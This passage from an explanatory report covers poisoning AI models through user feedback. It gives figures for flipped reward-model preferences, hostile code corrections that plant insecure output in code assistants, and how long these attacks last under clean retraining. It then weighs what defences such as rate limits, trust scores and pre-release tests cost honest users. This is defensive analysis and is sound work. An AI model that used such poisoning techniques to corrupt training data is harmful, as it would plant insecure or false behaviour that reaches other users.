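A reward model is one possible safeguard, since votes then affect the assistant only indirectly, but reward models are vulnerable too. *SAFER* (2025) reversed 0.5% to 5% of the preferences used to train two small reward models, choosing those most relevant to safety. The models became substantially worse at judging safety, while their scores on ordinary chat held up. An ordinary user could not select votes so precisely, but the result shows that a small amount of bad data may be enough to damage a reward model. *SAFER* also used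 the same selection technique to clean preference data.

### Attacks through code feedback

Some code assistants can give attackers more control because they learn from the code that users write in place of a suggestion. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) attacked two such systems that they had built from published designs.

The first system stored users' corrections and showed similar ones to the model with later requests. It accepted 88 of 94 hostile corrections, but the complete attack succeeded on only 0.6% to 8.8% of other users' requests.

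The second repeatedly retrained a model with 350 million parameters on users' code. Nine hostile samples out of 85,082 were enough to make the model write what the attacker wanted in 21% to 69% of the targeted situations, depending on the content. When hostile samples made up 1% of the data, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

Later training on clean feedback weakened the attacks. After four clean rounds, the smallest attack no longer worked, while the largest still succeeded 31% to 96% of the time. Repeating an attack restored most or all of its effect. Sun and colleagues estimate that about ten accounts could manipulate a service with 100,000 users who share their data, if every account gave the same amount of feedback.

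Cursor Tab is harder to attack in this way because its users accept or reject the model's own suggestions. But the voter in Hillel and colleagues' study was in much the same position and still managed to spread insecure code.

Sun and colleagues also tried three existing methods for detecting poisoned data. When 1% of the samples were hostile, hostile samples made up about 1% or less of what each method removed, so the methods did no better than discarding feedback at random. When there was no attack, two of the three discarded 35% and 46% of the feedback.

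### What the defences cost honest users

Because hostile feedback is hard to recognise by its content, companies can instead limit how much influence one person has. Bursztein suggests capping the number of examples from each user or giving less weight to each further report. If a user's first report counts in full, the second as a half, the third as a third and so on, 100 reports count as about five. The same rule discounts most of the work of someone who carefully reports 100 real errors. An attacker can avoid the limit by using 100 accounts to send one report each, and Bursztein says that limits of this kind have fuelled a black market in accounts.

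Judging feedback partly by the account's reputation makes new fake accounts less useful. Sun and colleagues propose starting with feedback from trusted accounts, such as those of verified users, and using it to identify feedback that looks different. Attackers could still buy or borrow trusted accounts, and honest newcomers would have less say. A company also has to know who gave which feedback. Anthropic removes the link between a rated chat and the user's ID before using the chat, so it would have to assess the account first.

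*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) proposes a similar measure for text that developers collect from the web, where attackers can plant comments. Developers would give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Such pages make up a significant part of the web, so the measure would also reduce the influence of many honest writers.

Cross-checks between users favour the majority. A doctor who corrects a popular medical myth may get a low trust score, unless the company pays experts to review disagreements. Cross-checks also don't help with subjects that honest users never vote on, such as the animal that Hillel and colleagues invented.

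Their attack relies on contrived prompts. A company could exclude conversations that contain them from training, but that would also discard votes on the equally odd prompts people write for games, fiction and role-play. The attack also worked with several different wordings, so blocking one would achieve little.

A company could also let votes change a model's tone but hold back factual changes until someone has checked them. Training doesn't separate the two, as the upper-bound experiment showed, so the company would have to compare the model's answers before and after training and review any factual changes. This would also delay honest corrections, including urgent ones such as a new warning about a medicine. Hillel and colleagues call for stronger defences but do not test this one or any other.

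Testing a new version before release delays improvements for everyone. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of ordinary cases and known attacks that the new version has to handle correctly. A fixed test catches only what its makers thought to include, and they would not think to include a question about an animal that does not exist. He also recommends running the old and new versions on the same traffic and comparing the results. This could reveal an unexpected change, such as a sudden rise in one insecure coding habit, but most updates change many answers for good reasons, so somebody has to work out which changes are harmful.

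If an attack gets through, the company can go back to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, but this also discards whatever the model has learned from honest feedback since then. If the company has recorded which votes went into which version, it could instead remove the hostile votes and retrain. Continuing to train the current model on clean feedback would take less work, but the effects of Sun and colleagues' largest attack lasted through four rounds of such training.
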